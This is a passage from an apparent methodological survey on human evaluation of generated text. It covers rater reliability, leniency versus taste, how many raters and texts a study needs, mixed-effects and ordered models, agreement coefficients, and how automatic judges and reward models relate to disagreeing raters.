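Suppose Rosa scores 50 texts twice, and her two sets of scores correlate at 0.7. Tom is just as consistent. If he had the same taste as Rosa, comparing his scores with hers would be like comparing two of her own sessions, so their scores should also correlate at about 0.7. A difference in leniency would not change the correlation. If their scores correlate at only 0.3, chance cannot explain the gap.

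Psychologists estimate how well the two would agree without random error by using the correction for attenuation:

$$\rho_{AB} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}$$

Here $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between the two raters, and $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$ are their retest correlations. For Rosa and Tom, the result is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If their scores vary equally, general quality accounts for 0.3 of the variation in each person's scores, the interaction for 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and random error for the remaining 0.3.

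In the art ratings of Leder and colleagues, the variance shares imply a retest correlation of about 0.73 for paintings and 0.79 for faces, but correlations between women of only 0.19 and 0.50. Correcting for retest unreliability raises the correlations between women to only about 0.25 and 0.63, so the women did differ in taste, and more so for paintings.

The translation scores of Kocmi and colleagues give a very different result. Dividing the correlation between the two groups (0.48) by the first group's retest correlation (0.40) gives 1.2, which is impossible for a true correlation. This is probably because the second group was more consistent than the first. The result falls to 1 or below only if the second group's retest correlation was at least 0.58. Even so, people's scores matched another group's scores at least as well as their own from two months earlier, so there is no sign of stable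 individual taste.

When raters make choices or assign labels, two people with the same tendencies should disagree about as often as one person disagrees with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues found that people disagreed with themselves 26% of the time and with each other 33% of the time, so chance alone could produce about three quarters of the disagreement between people. The rest could come from strictness rather than taste, because some people may have a lower threshold for calling a text offensive. The gap was largest for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers usually consider an objective task. There, people disagreed with themselves 27% of the time and with each other 41% of the time.

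The same reasoning weakens the evidence from MultiPref, since slips as frequent as those in the three-day retest could explain all the disagreement there.

Across versions of the Japanese translation task, two scores were 5.5 to 14.1 points apart when the same person gave both, and 13.4 to 20.0 points apart when different people did. If the differences are normally distributed, random error accounts for 14% to 55% of the variance of the differences between people, calculated by squaring the ratio of the same-person difference to the two-person difference for each version. The rest includes both leniency and the interaction between rater and translation.

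These calculations assume that the random errors in the two sessions are independent, but they aren't if people remember their first scores. If memory had raised Rosa's and Tom's retest correlations from 0.5 to 0.7, the corrected correlation should have been 0.6, not 0.43. This could have happened with the Japanese translations, because the translators saw both copies in one campaign and could go back and change earlier scores. By contrast, a change of taste between sessions makes two people look more alike than they were.

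The retest must also use texts that vary as much in quality as those used to compare the raters, because a correlation falls when the texts are about equally good, even if the raters are just as careful. Finally, the correction magnifies sampling error. With 50 texts, a correlation of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.13. Dividing the correlation by 0.7 raises its standard error to about 0.19, even if the 0.7 is known exactly.

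### The argument that most of it is noise

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many of the ratings used to train chatbots do not express a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on. People also form opinions on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better, but doubt that they are stable for questions about values.

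Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale, and 44 of the 136 involved exactly the same message and answer. One participant gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 exchanges gave people no basis for a stable preference, and that people had constructed a preference on the spot in another 14.

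Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because their scores differed, so the cases show that large reversals happen but not how often. PRISM participants also scored each opening answer alongside answers from other models. The same greeting might reasonably get a higher score next to three bad answers than next to three good ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues also use PluriHarms, a collection of harmfulness ratings for prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave scores about 13 points higher than the rest. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise that averages out. But part of the difference may come from the scale, since an annotator who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

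*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view and treats differences in preference data, which it calls human label variation, as expressions of human diversity rather than errors. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) defines this term to include genuine disagreement, ambiguous texts, uncertain annotators and questions with several correct answers. An uncertain annotator may well answer differently next week, so the term covers some differences that would recur if the question were asked again and some that would not. Only a retest or a successful prediction can show which kind a dataset contains.

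Carelessness could explain some of the weakest agreement, such as the correlation of 0.04 between crowd workers who rated style, or the kappa of 0.10 among general readers of literary imitations who judged which text was closer to the author's style. It does not fit the results of the trained writers, who reached a kappa of 0.58 on the same question. People who often contradicted themselves could hardly have agreed so well with one another.

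Attentive people can be inconsistent too. Kocmi and colleagues planted translations with part of the text replaced by random words, and annotators scored the intact version higher 86% of the time. Yet their scores correlated at only 0.40 with those from two months later. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, three people barely agreed when choosing between answers (kappas from −0.02 to 0.23 across the three pairs of raters). The same people agreed better on a yes-or-no question (0.38 to 0.51), whereas carelessness alone should have led to poor agreement on both tasks.

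Some disagreement comes from errors that even careful raters overlook. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), separate groups of translation experts agreed more after reviewing the errors marked earlier. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) gave translators text in which a language model had already marked errors. The translators agreed more with one another and with their own scores two months later, though partly because they all started from the same suggestions.

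Vague instructions explain a different part of the disagreement. When Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues introduced clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a scale with described levels, the average gap between two people's scores for the same item fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. When one person scored an item twice, the gap fell only from 5.9 to 5.5, a drop within the margin of error. The changes therefore seem to have reduced lasting differences between people, perhaps over what a score of 70 means, more than they reduced slips.

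Repeating the task would not reveal such differences. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, and each may apply their own meaning consistently. The same problem arose with "by evening" and the psychiatrists' scale for boundaries.

Some studies ask raters to use their own judgment, so disagreement doesn't mean that the instructions failed. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three people scored 100 pieces of creative writing with the same rubric but were free to judge quality for themselves. In Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues told annotators to follow their own opinion rather than a rubric.

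Order effects are probably too small to explain much. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read pairs of answers, found no general bias towards the first or the second, though individual biases in opposite directions could still cancel out. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues found that a translation's position on the screen hardly mattered and that a better translation beside it lowered its score by only about half a point out of 100. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale, but similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference.

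Close choices are a more likely source of chance variation. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, annotators who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed with each other more often. A rater may also be sure that both answers are fine but still have to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) therefore treats forced choice as a source of variation separate from both error and real differences between raters. If the rater chooses the other answer in a retest, the change will count as random error, even though their opinion of the answers has not changed.

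### Where the studies agree and conflict

The studies agree most clearly that raters differ in leniency. A and B did, as did the psychiatrists and probably the crowd workers who rated style. One psychiatrist, however, was strict on some criteria and generous on others.

The studies conflict about individual taste, which showed clearly in the ratings of A and B but hardly at all in choices between chatbot answers. The result in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) falls in between. In its method, a language model is given examples of one person's judgements and predicts that person's other judgements. With eight examples, the model correctly predicted 50.1% of the person's judgements of harmlessness, compared with 46.0% when the examples came from other people. For helpfulness, the figures were 52.5% and 48.3%.

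An advantage of about four points could come from strictness as much as taste. On most of the harmlessness items, always guessing the person's most frequent label was right 50.2% of the time, slightly more than the language model's 49.0% on the same items. For helpfulness, the model did better than this rule (52.7% against 46.4%), so it had learned more than which labels a person tends to use. But what it learned beyond that could still be what the group as a whole considers helpful.

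Choices between stories show stronger signs of taste. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 60 pairs of stories on six questions. The researchers fitted 18 mixed-effects models, and in 12 of them the choices varied more between people than between pairs of stories. This variation between people means some leaned towards one source of stories more than others did. It cannot be leniency, because they were choosing between two stories. However, seven people are too few to measure this variation precisely, and the 18 results are not independent because the same people produced them all.

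How much people disagree also depends on the texts. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 generated responses, and their scores correlated at 0.967 on average. General quality must have accounted for nearly all the variation in those scores, which is possible only when some responses are much better than others. Alternative wordings from a good generator are all acceptable, so small differences in taste and small rating errors make up a larger share of the variation.

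*Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared rater agreement on several kinds of generated text, using an index that reaches 1 when all raters give the same score. Agreement was about 0.88 or higher for headlines and translations, but only 0.70 to 0.77 for paraphrases, the task closest to judging alternative wordings. The paraphrases also had lower average scores, and raters were often unsure whether a change of structure had altered the meaning. Some of their disagreement was therefore about meaning rather than which wording was better.

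## Designing evaluations with human raters

Evaluators usually compare two text generators by the average score raters give each. This works well when raters differ only in leniency or by chance, but the averages can be misleading when raters differ in taste.

Suppose Rosa scores three wordings 5, 2 and 4, and Tom scores them 2, 5 and 4. The first two tie at 3.5, although each is one rater's favourite. The third has the highest average, 4, although neither rater likes it best. The third is a sensible compromise if Rosa and Tom have to read the same text, but if the system can give them different texts, each could get the wording they scored 5.

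Comparisons of whole systems have the same problem. In each row of this invented example, system X leads by an average of 0.2 points across 100 raters.

| Raters who prefer X | Raters who prefer Y | X's average lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100, by 0.2 points | None | 0.2 |
| 60, by 1 point | 40, by 1 point | 0.2 |
| 40, by 2 points | 60, by 1 point | 0.2 |

Replacing Y with X would please everybody slightly in the first case, but it would leave 40 people worse off in the second and 60 in the third. The average for the restaurant template, which user A liked and user B did not, hid a split of this kind. A larger sample would measure the 0.2 more precisely, but it wouldn't show which row is correct.

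### How many raters and how many texts

Suppose $R$ raters each score both generators' versions of the same $I$ inputs, where an input is one content to be put into words. For rater $r$ and input $i$, subtract Y's score from X's:

$$d_{ri} = \delta + u_r + v_i + e_{ri}$$

Here $\delta$ is X's true average lead, $u_r$ is how much more rater $r$ favours X than the average rater does, and $v_i$ is how much better than usual X does on input $i$. The remainder, $e_{ri}$, combines the rater's liking for these particular texts with random error. Leniency has cancelled out. The mean of all the differences estimates $\delta$, and the variance of that estimate is

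$$\text{Var}(\hat\delta) = \frac{\tau_R^2}{R} + \frac{\tau_I^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2}{R\,I}$$

where $\tau_R^2$ is the variance of $u_r$ between raters, $\tau_I^2$ the variance of $v_i$ between inputs, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of $e_{ri}$. The square root is the standard error. More inputs reduce the second and third terms but do nothing to the first.

Take the invented values $\tau_R^2 = 0.5$, $\tau_I^2 = 0.3$ and $\sigma^2 = 2.0$, and a budget of 200 rated pairs.

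| Design | $\tau_R^2/R$ | $\tau_I^2/I$ | $\sigma^2/(RI)$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 raters × 100 inputs | 0.250 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.513 |
| 20 raters × 10 inputs | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.255 |

The standard error is half as large when the same amount of work is divided among 20 raters instead of two. With two raters, it would stay at 0.5 even if they scored a million inputs. A significance test meant to generalise to other raters would also have only about one degree of freedom, so X's lead would have to exceed 6 points to be significant, but the largest possible lead on a five-point scale is 4. With 20 raters, a lead of about 0.54 would be enough.

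The usual paired test across inputs leaves out the first term. For the design with two raters, it would give a standard error of about 0.11 instead of 0.51. Even if people in general had no preference between the generators, the test would show a significant difference about two times in three.

Raters can judge different inputs. If each of the 20 raters had 10 inputs of their own, the standard error would fall to 0.19, because the study would cover 200 inputs. With 200 raters judging one pair each, it would be 0.12, but one judgement per rater would be too few to measure each rater's taste.

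Using more raters does not always make an evaluation more precise. Sixty colleagues' ratings of a travel system implied that their liking for particular systems varied by only about 0.13 points, which makes $\tau_R^2$ about 0.03 for a difference between two systems. If the other two values stayed the same, the standard error would be 0.17 with two raters and 0.20 with twenty. But two raters are too few to show whether raters' preferences vary this little.

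Researchers disagree about how to spend a fixed budget. Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item than the usual three to five. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that labeling new items can be better than relabeling the same ones, given a large enough budget and certain assumptions about two-way choices. The two positions are compatible if new items bring new raters. Pandita and colleagues used simulations to find the best design at the smallest budget that was enough to detect the less accurate model. For chatbot conversations, where the same people had judged every item, the best design had 40 raters per item. For online comments, where people had judged batches of 20 and different batches had different raters, it had one rating per comment.

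### Eight systems and three raters

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, re-examined their own benchmark and found that its ranking of eight language models depended on who the raters were. The models had summarised Bangla sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent speakers had scored every model's summaries of 290 sentences from 1 to 5 for how well they captured the emotion, for a total of 6,960 scores.

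Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight models, 19 differed significantly in a paired test across sentences, but none did in a test that treated the raters as the sample. The second result doesn't prove that the models are equally good, because a test with three raters has very little power. But the ranking was clearly unstable. Google's Gemma 3 ranked first when all three raters were included, while Claude 3 Haiku ranked first when one rater was left out and last when a different one was.

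Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking of the models would take 27 raters, and that three raters could never produce one, however many sentences they scored. The variance formula supports the claim that scoring more sentences cannot make up for having too few raters. But 27 is probably too low, because they appear to have assumed that the observed differences between the models' average scores were real. Those differences were smaller than rater disagreement alone would be expected to produce, so the scores give no evidence that the models differ.

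The results for each rater suggest a reason for the disagreement. One rater gave about a third of a point more for every additional emoji, another gave 0.09 points more, and the third had no significant preference about the number of emojis. The models' scores, averaged over the raters, rose with the number of emojis, as if people in general preferred more of them.

### Mixed-effects models and ordered scales

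Real data are rarely as tidy as the formula assumes, because raters skip texts or see different ones. A mixed-effects model can estimate the same quantities from incomplete data. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, describe a version for comparing systems. With two systems, it amounts to

$$y_{ris} = \mu + a_r + b_i + (\delta + u_r + v_i)\,x_s + e_{ris}$$

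where $x_s$ is 1 for X's text and 0 for Y's. The term $a_r$ is the rater's leniency, and $b_i$ allows some inputs to get higher scores than others whichever system writes the text. Researchers sometimes include only these two and leave out $u_r$ and $v_i$. That model allows raters to differ in strictness but assumes that they all prefer the same system to the same degree, so it would have missed the problem in the emoji study.

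No statistical model can make up for having few raters. If the estimate of $\tau_R^2$ from three raters is 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 20, even with no other source of uncertainty. With 20 raters and the same estimate, it runs from about 0.29 to 1.07.

Howcroft and Rieser's main recommendation concerns the scale. The model above treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. An ordered probit model instead assumes that a rater forms an impression on a continuous scale, which thresholds $c_1$ to $c_4$ divide into five scores:

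$$P(y = k) = \Phi(c_k - \eta) - \Phi(c_{k-1} - \eta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the sum of the system, rater and input effects, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The outermost thresholds, $c_0$ and $c_5$, are minus and plus infinity. Suppose the other thresholds are −2, −1, 0 and 2, so that a score of 4 covers twice as wide a range of impressions as a 3. Raising $\eta$ from 0 to 1 then increases the average score from 3.34 to 3.98, but raising $\eta$ from 1 to 2 increases it only to 4.48.

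In Howcroft and Rieser's simulations, the ordered model detected real differences more often than the linear one, and was about as powerful with 50 items as the linear model with 100. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because they generated the scores from an ordered model. The basic ordered model also gives every rater the same thresholds, so a rater who likes extreme scores can still appear to have different tastes.

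### Whether raters have to agree

Researchers often judge the quality of ratings by an agreement coefficient. Cohen's kappa is $(P_o - P_e)/(1 - P_e)$, where $P_o$ is the share of texts to which two raters give the same score and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. Krippendorff's alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers can set alpha to treat a three-point gap as worse than a one-point gap.

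The argument for requiring high agreement is that it makes results reproducible. If raters working independently give a text the same score, other raters probably would too. Low agreement can be a sign of vague instructions or careless raters. By the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's widely used thresholds, researchers should discard data with an agreement coefficient below 0.67 and fully trust only data with 0.8 or more.

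In *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) argue that this standard doesn't suit generated text. They examined 135 papers from 2008 to 2018 that included human evaluations. Only 24 reported agreement, and the average was 0.40 for Cohen's kappa and 0.62 for alpha, so most of the evaluations would fail it. They say agreement is low partly because two people can validly disagree about whether a sentence is fluent. In *Rethinking the agreement in human evaluation tasks* (2018), they warned that trying to eliminate disagreement could reward text that is less like natural human language. For example, raters told to deduct a point for every relative clause would agree very well, but their scores would not show whether readers dislike relative clauses.

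Kappa also penalises differences in leniency between raters. User B and the invented rater C put ten versions of the Chanpen Thai recommendation in the same order, but C nearly always scored one point lower, and their kappa is −0.11. Users A and B ordered most pairs of versions in opposite ways, but their kappa is higher, at 0.04, because they happened to give three versions the same score. Selecting raters by kappa would therefore wrongly favour A and B over B and C.

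Amidei and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a correlation alongside kappa. They use Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which considers only pairs of texts to which each rater gave two different scores. It is the share of these pairs that the raters ordered the same way minus the share they ordered oppositely. Gamma is 1 for raters B and C and −0.64 for A and B. For 5,822 image descriptions that three experts scored from 1 to 4, kappa was 0.52 and gamma 0.98. The scores are unusable by Krippendorff's standard, but the experts ranked the descriptions almost identically and differed mainly in how strictly they scored.

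Gamma can overstate agreement because it ignores ties. Suppose two raters answer a yes-or-no question about ten texts. One says yes to nine of them, and the other says yes to only one, which is among those nine. They give the same answer for just two texts, but gamma is 1 because only one pair of texts is untied for both raters, and they order that pair the same way.

A comparison of generators depends on how much raters differ in their preference for one system over the other, which neither coefficient measures. Raters who agree poorly about single texts can still give a precise comparison if there are enough of them, because their errors average out. Raters can also agree well about which texts are terrible but disagree about which of two good systems is better. It is reasonable to require high agreement on factual questions, such as whether a text mentions the price, but $\tau_R^2$ is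 more informative for preferences.

### Indices that are high whatever the raters prefer

When nearly all the scores are the same, kappa can be close to zero even though raters usually agree. This is called the kappa paradox, and researchers often report a different index when it happens. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), raters of stories agreed 80% of the time on one criterion but had a kappa of only 0.18. Across all the criteria, kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.41, while an alternative called AC2 ranged from 0.55 to 0.76.

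The most lenient of these indices counts scores within one point of each other as agreement. In *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, Ma and Miyao (2026) had three people rate test sentences for grammar, fluency and clarity on a five-point scale. Pairs of raters were within one point of each other 98.2% of the time, but the average score was 4.54, with a standard deviation of about 0.55. If 57% of scores were 5, 40% were 4 and 3% were 3, the average and spread would be the same, and two people assigning scores at random in these proportions would be within one point about 97% of the time. The result supports Ma and Miyao's conclusion that the sentences were good, which was the purpose of the check, but it would not be evidence that the raters preferred the same sentences.

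Raters can have opposite preferences and still score perfectly on an index that counts ratings within one point as agreement. This happens if one rater gives a 5 wherever the other gives a 4, and a 4 wherever the other gives a 5. Something similar may have happened in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluated automatic summaries of legal reasoning. When rating the form of the summaries, the raters were always within one point of each other and gave identical scores 78.6% of the time, but kappa was −0.11. These figures would result if one rater marked down two of 28 summaries and the other marked down four different ones.

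*RupeeBias* (2026) reports "almost perfect" agreement about translations on an index that replaces chance agreement with $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of categories:

$$\text{PABAK} = \frac{k P_o - 1}{k - 1}$$

At the same level of agreement, offering raters more categories raises the index, even if they never use the extra ones. With 80% agreement, the index is 0.60 for two categories and 0.75 for five.

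*Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* measures rater agreement with an index that compares the variance of the raters' scores for a text with the largest possible variance. The overall value was 0.84, and the researchers averaged each text's two scores to obtain the "ground truth". But the index would still be at least 0.84 if the two raters' scores were completely unrelated and each had a standard deviation of 0.8.

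When nearly every score is a 5, asking raters to choose between two texts will reveal more than switching to a different agreement coefficient. Researchers who avoid kappa have good reason to, since one or two texts can change it greatly when low scores are rare. The indices that give higher values do show that raters found nearly every text acceptable. But two good generators both produce mostly acceptable texts, so a comparison has to show which texts people prefer.

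### Choosing raters and giving them criteria

Raters should resemble the people who will read the texts, particularly in what they know and how they understand the words. For example, people who know marine forecasts should rate forecasts written for oil rigs. Trained writers and general readers can also prefer different versions of literary prose. If a system has two audiences, the study needs enough raters from each to estimate results for both. Even if the raters match the readers in age or nationality, the study still needs many of them, because people with the same background often differ a great deal.

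Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026) derived their evaluation criteria from readers' ratings in *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*. They recruited self-described native German speakers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Linguists helped draw up about 40 pairs of opposite adjectives for translations and about 40 for summaries. Participants in a small trial rated how helpful each pair was, and the researchers used these ratings to cut each list to about 20. Hundreds of people then rated texts on the remaining pairs. A factor analysis, which finds groups of pairs whose ratings rise and fall together, produced four criteria for each task. The criteria for translations were precision, complexity, grammaticality and transparency.

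Factor analysis shows which qualities raters distinguish, but not how much each rater cares about them. To learn that, researchers also have to ask raters which text they prefer. Asking about properties and preference separately helps explain disagreements. For example, two raters may both find a text complicated, but only one may like it less for that reason.

When a question is about a property of the text, defining that property clearly is worth the effort. Howcroft and Rieser used a set of texts about restaurants that crowd workers had scored twice. Agreement was higher the second time, when the raters had been trained and scored each criterion separately.

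Checks for careless work are safer when they don't penalise unusual taste. Pham and colleagues used checks of this kind. They removed people who finished in less than 40% of the expected time or gave a text the same score on every scale. They also repeated two adjective pairs for each text and removed inconsistent answers. Removing raters who disagree with the majority is riskier because it would penalise unusual taste and make the remaining raters look more alike than readers are.

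### Reporting results by rater

Pham and colleagues published only the average of the 10 to 20 ratings for each text, so nobody can tell from the published data whether raters found a text with a middling score mediocre or disagreed about it. Pandita and colleagues point out that many datasets also lack lasting identifiers for raters. Without such an identifier, which can be an anonymous number, nobody can follow a rater's judgements from text to text.

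Comparing results by rater can reveal a problem with the instructions. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), five annotators judged whether 30 outputs kept to the scope of the request. One annotator marked a single output "Below Target", while another gave 13 outputs that rating. The researchers concluded that the annotators had interpreted the rubric differently. The annotators also judged five questions twice, which let the researchers check each person's consistency.

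With few texts per rater, however, individual results exaggerate differences in taste. Suppose every rater truly prefers X by 0.5 points and judges ten pairs, with $\sigma^2 = 2$ as before. About 13% of them will still score Y higher on average by chance. The mixed-effects model corrects for this by estimating the true spread of preferences, $\tau_R^2$. If $\tau_R^2$ is 0.5 and preferences follow a bell curve around the same 0.5-point average, about 24% of people really prefer Y, and a larger sample will not reduce that share. A report should give the estimated spread along with the average lead.

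### What papers report

Most published evaluations fall well short of this. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) started from 9,172 papers at major computational linguistics conferences from 2023 to 2025, found 1,891 that evaluated longer generated texts with human raters, and read 284 of these in full. Only about half of the papers included guidelines for the raters or justified the qualities they asked about. Very few reported measures of statistical confidence or calculated the sample size they needed. In an earlier survey that Howcroft and Rieser cite, only 55% of papers gave the number of participants. The typical study had 100 items and four raters, which is closer to the two-rater design above than to the twenty-rater one.

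Human evaluation is becoming less common. Mei and colleagues found that 66% of papers on longer generated texts used it in 2024 and 43% in 2025, while the use of language models as judges appears to be rising.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Reporting improved over the period, but papers often left out agreement values and the raters' training, language proficiency and background, especially when the purpose of the annotation was to evaluate a model.

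The labels in both surveys would fall short of Krippendorff's threshold of 0.67. The people who labelled papers for Kunilovskaya and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.585 before settling their differences. Mei and colleagues' trainees reached a kappa of 0.51 against the lead researchers' answers to yes-or-no questions. These questions are mostly factual, so the threshold is very demanding for opinions about style.

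### A procedure for comparing two generators

1. Decide who will read the texts and whether everyone will get the same wording. If so, the average lead matters most. If the system can adapt, the differences between readers matter as much.
2. Have both generators express the same contents. Show the two versions together, in random order and without naming the generators. Ask which one the rater prefers and by how much, and ask about specific properties separately.
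3. Run a pilot with at least ten raters and ten shared inputs, and repeat some pairs a week later to measure random error. Use the results to estimate $\tau_R^2$, $\tau_I^2$ and $\sigma^2$.
4. Choose the numbers of raters and inputs from these estimates, a step that *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) calls a D-study. For an 80% chance of detecting a lead, the standard error should be about the lead divided by 2.8. With the invented variances and a lead of 0.5, 25 raters with ten inputs each of their own would be enough (250 pairs). With shared inputs, it would take about 35 raters and 20 inputs (700 pairs).
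5. Before collecting the main data, write down the main question, the test, the groups to compare and the rules for excluding raters.
6. Fit a mixed-effects model in which the lead can vary between raters and between inputs. Use the ordered version if the answers are points on a short scale.
7. Report the average lead with its confidence interval, the estimated share of people who prefer each generator, and the result for each rater. Publish the individual judgements with anonymous rater numbers.

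## Automatic judges: predicting the average rater or a particular one

Evaluators can also have a program rate the texts. The two common kinds of automatic judge are the prompted judge, a general-purpose language model given the texts and scoring instructions, and the reward model, which is trained on people's choices. Developers test both kinds against human ratings that the judge has not seen. They usually report accuracy (the share of choices the judge predicts correctly) or the correlation between the judge's scores and the raters' average. Both figures depend partly on how much the raters agree with one another.

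### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose 60% of raters prefer text X to text Y. A judge that always picks X matches a randomly drawn rater 60% of the time, and no judge can do better without knowing who the rater is. Over a whole test, the highest possible agreement rate is the average share of raters in the majority. If raters split 90 to 10 on half the pairs and 60 to 40 on the other half, that rate is 75%. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proves in general that the most accurate possible judge predicts the majority vote.

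Testing the judge against a panel's majority label raises the highest accuracy it can reach only a little, because small panels vary. When 60% of people prefer X, a majority of three random raters prefers X 65% of the time, and a majority of five does so 68% of the time.

Two random raters agree on this pair only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so a judge that always picks X agrees with people more often (60%) than they agree with each other. This is because it always sides with the majority, not because it has special insight into the texts.

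The accuracy of a judge built for one known rater has a different ceiling, set by that person's consistency. In the three-day retest of chatbot choices, people picked the same side 68% of the time. If everyone chooses against their settled preference at the same rate on every pair, that rate is 20% (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), and a judge that always predicted those preferences would match 80% of the recorded choices. If some pairs are harder than others, the ceiling is lower.

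### Separating the judge's errors from the raters' disagreement

Disagreement between raters can make an automatic judge look better than it is. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) had the language model Claude 3 Sonnet decide whether one sentence follows from another, using items that five people had already labelled. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

| Items | Among people | People's majority and the model |
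|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58% of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agreed (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall the model seems to do as well as a person, but only because of the items people disagreed on. The comparison in the second row is a little unfair to the model, because Elangovan and colleagues selected those items for perfect agreement, and a sixth person would sometimes have disagreed. Still, the model's label differed from the unanimous one on 11% of them, and disagreement among the raters can't explain those errors.

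Other judges also fall well short of their ceiling. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each item. A prompted judge using a rating scale matched the most common label 34% of the time when two of the five had chosen it, and only 38% when three or four had. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested judges on 1,800 pairs of creative texts matched for accuracy and length. Reward models that write out their reasoning first predicted 81.8% of the human preferences, so the ceiling must be at least that high. Standard reward models predicted 52.7% and prompted judges 53.9%.

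*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that judges also agree less with people on texts that people disagree about. Some of this drop follows from the arithmetic above. The language models also disagreed more with one another on these texts, which is more informative because it suggests that the texts or the instructions were ambiguous.

### How many raters a judge is worth

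A good automatic judge can predict the average rating better than most individual raters can. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge's scores correlated more closely with the group's mean than 29 of the 36 raters' scores did, but the average of two raters did about as well as the judge. Averaging raters helps because it removes much of each person's taste and random error. If general quality accounts for 30% of the variation in each person's scores, one rater's scores correlate with it at 0.55, the average of two at 0.68 and the average of ten at 0.90. Averaging several runs of the judge helped much less, presumably because the runs share the same errors.

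Calderon and colleagues propose a test of whether a judge can replace human raters. It leaves out one rater at a time and checks, for each text, whether the judge's rating or the omitted rater's is closer to the remaining raters' ratings. A paired t-test across the texts, with an allowance for the cost of human work, determines whether the judge wins against that rater. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six language models passed.

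A judge can pass this test while never agreeing with a minority of raters. Suppose three of five raters always prefer the shorter text, two always prefer the longer one, and the judge always picks the shorter. When the test leaves out one of the three, the other four split evenly, so the judge and the absent rater tie. When it leaves out one of the two, three of the other four agree with the judge, so the judge wins. Any allowance for cost turns the ties into wins, and the judge then beats all five raters. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for tasks where minority opinions matter.

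### What a reward model learns from pooled choices

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability of a choice:

$$P(X \succ Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(X) - r(Y))}}$$

Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the choices as well as possible. If half of the raters always prefer X and the other half always prefer Y, the best fit is $r(X) = r(Y)$, the same as if every rater were indifferent. If the split is 60 to 40 in favor of X, X's reward is 0.41 higher, and a system that returns the highest-scoring text gives X to everyone.

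Pooled choices also lose the strength of each preference. In the earlier example, Rosa scored three wordings 5, 2 and 4 and Tom scored them 2, 5 and 4, so the third had the highest average. If they choose between pairs instead, they split on all three pairs, and the model gives every wording the same reward. Had their scores been 5, 1 and 2 and 1, 5 and 2, the third wording would have had the lowest average, but their choices would have been identical. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that, for this reason, nobody can recover the average reward from anonymous choices. If people make more slips when a choice is close, though, their choices do carry some information about strength. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using how long people take to choose as extra evidence.

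Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove what the model learns instead. They assume a finite set of texts, unlimited comparisons of pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model free to give each text any reward. Under these conditions, the rewards rank the texts by their Borda count, the average probability that a text beats each of the others:

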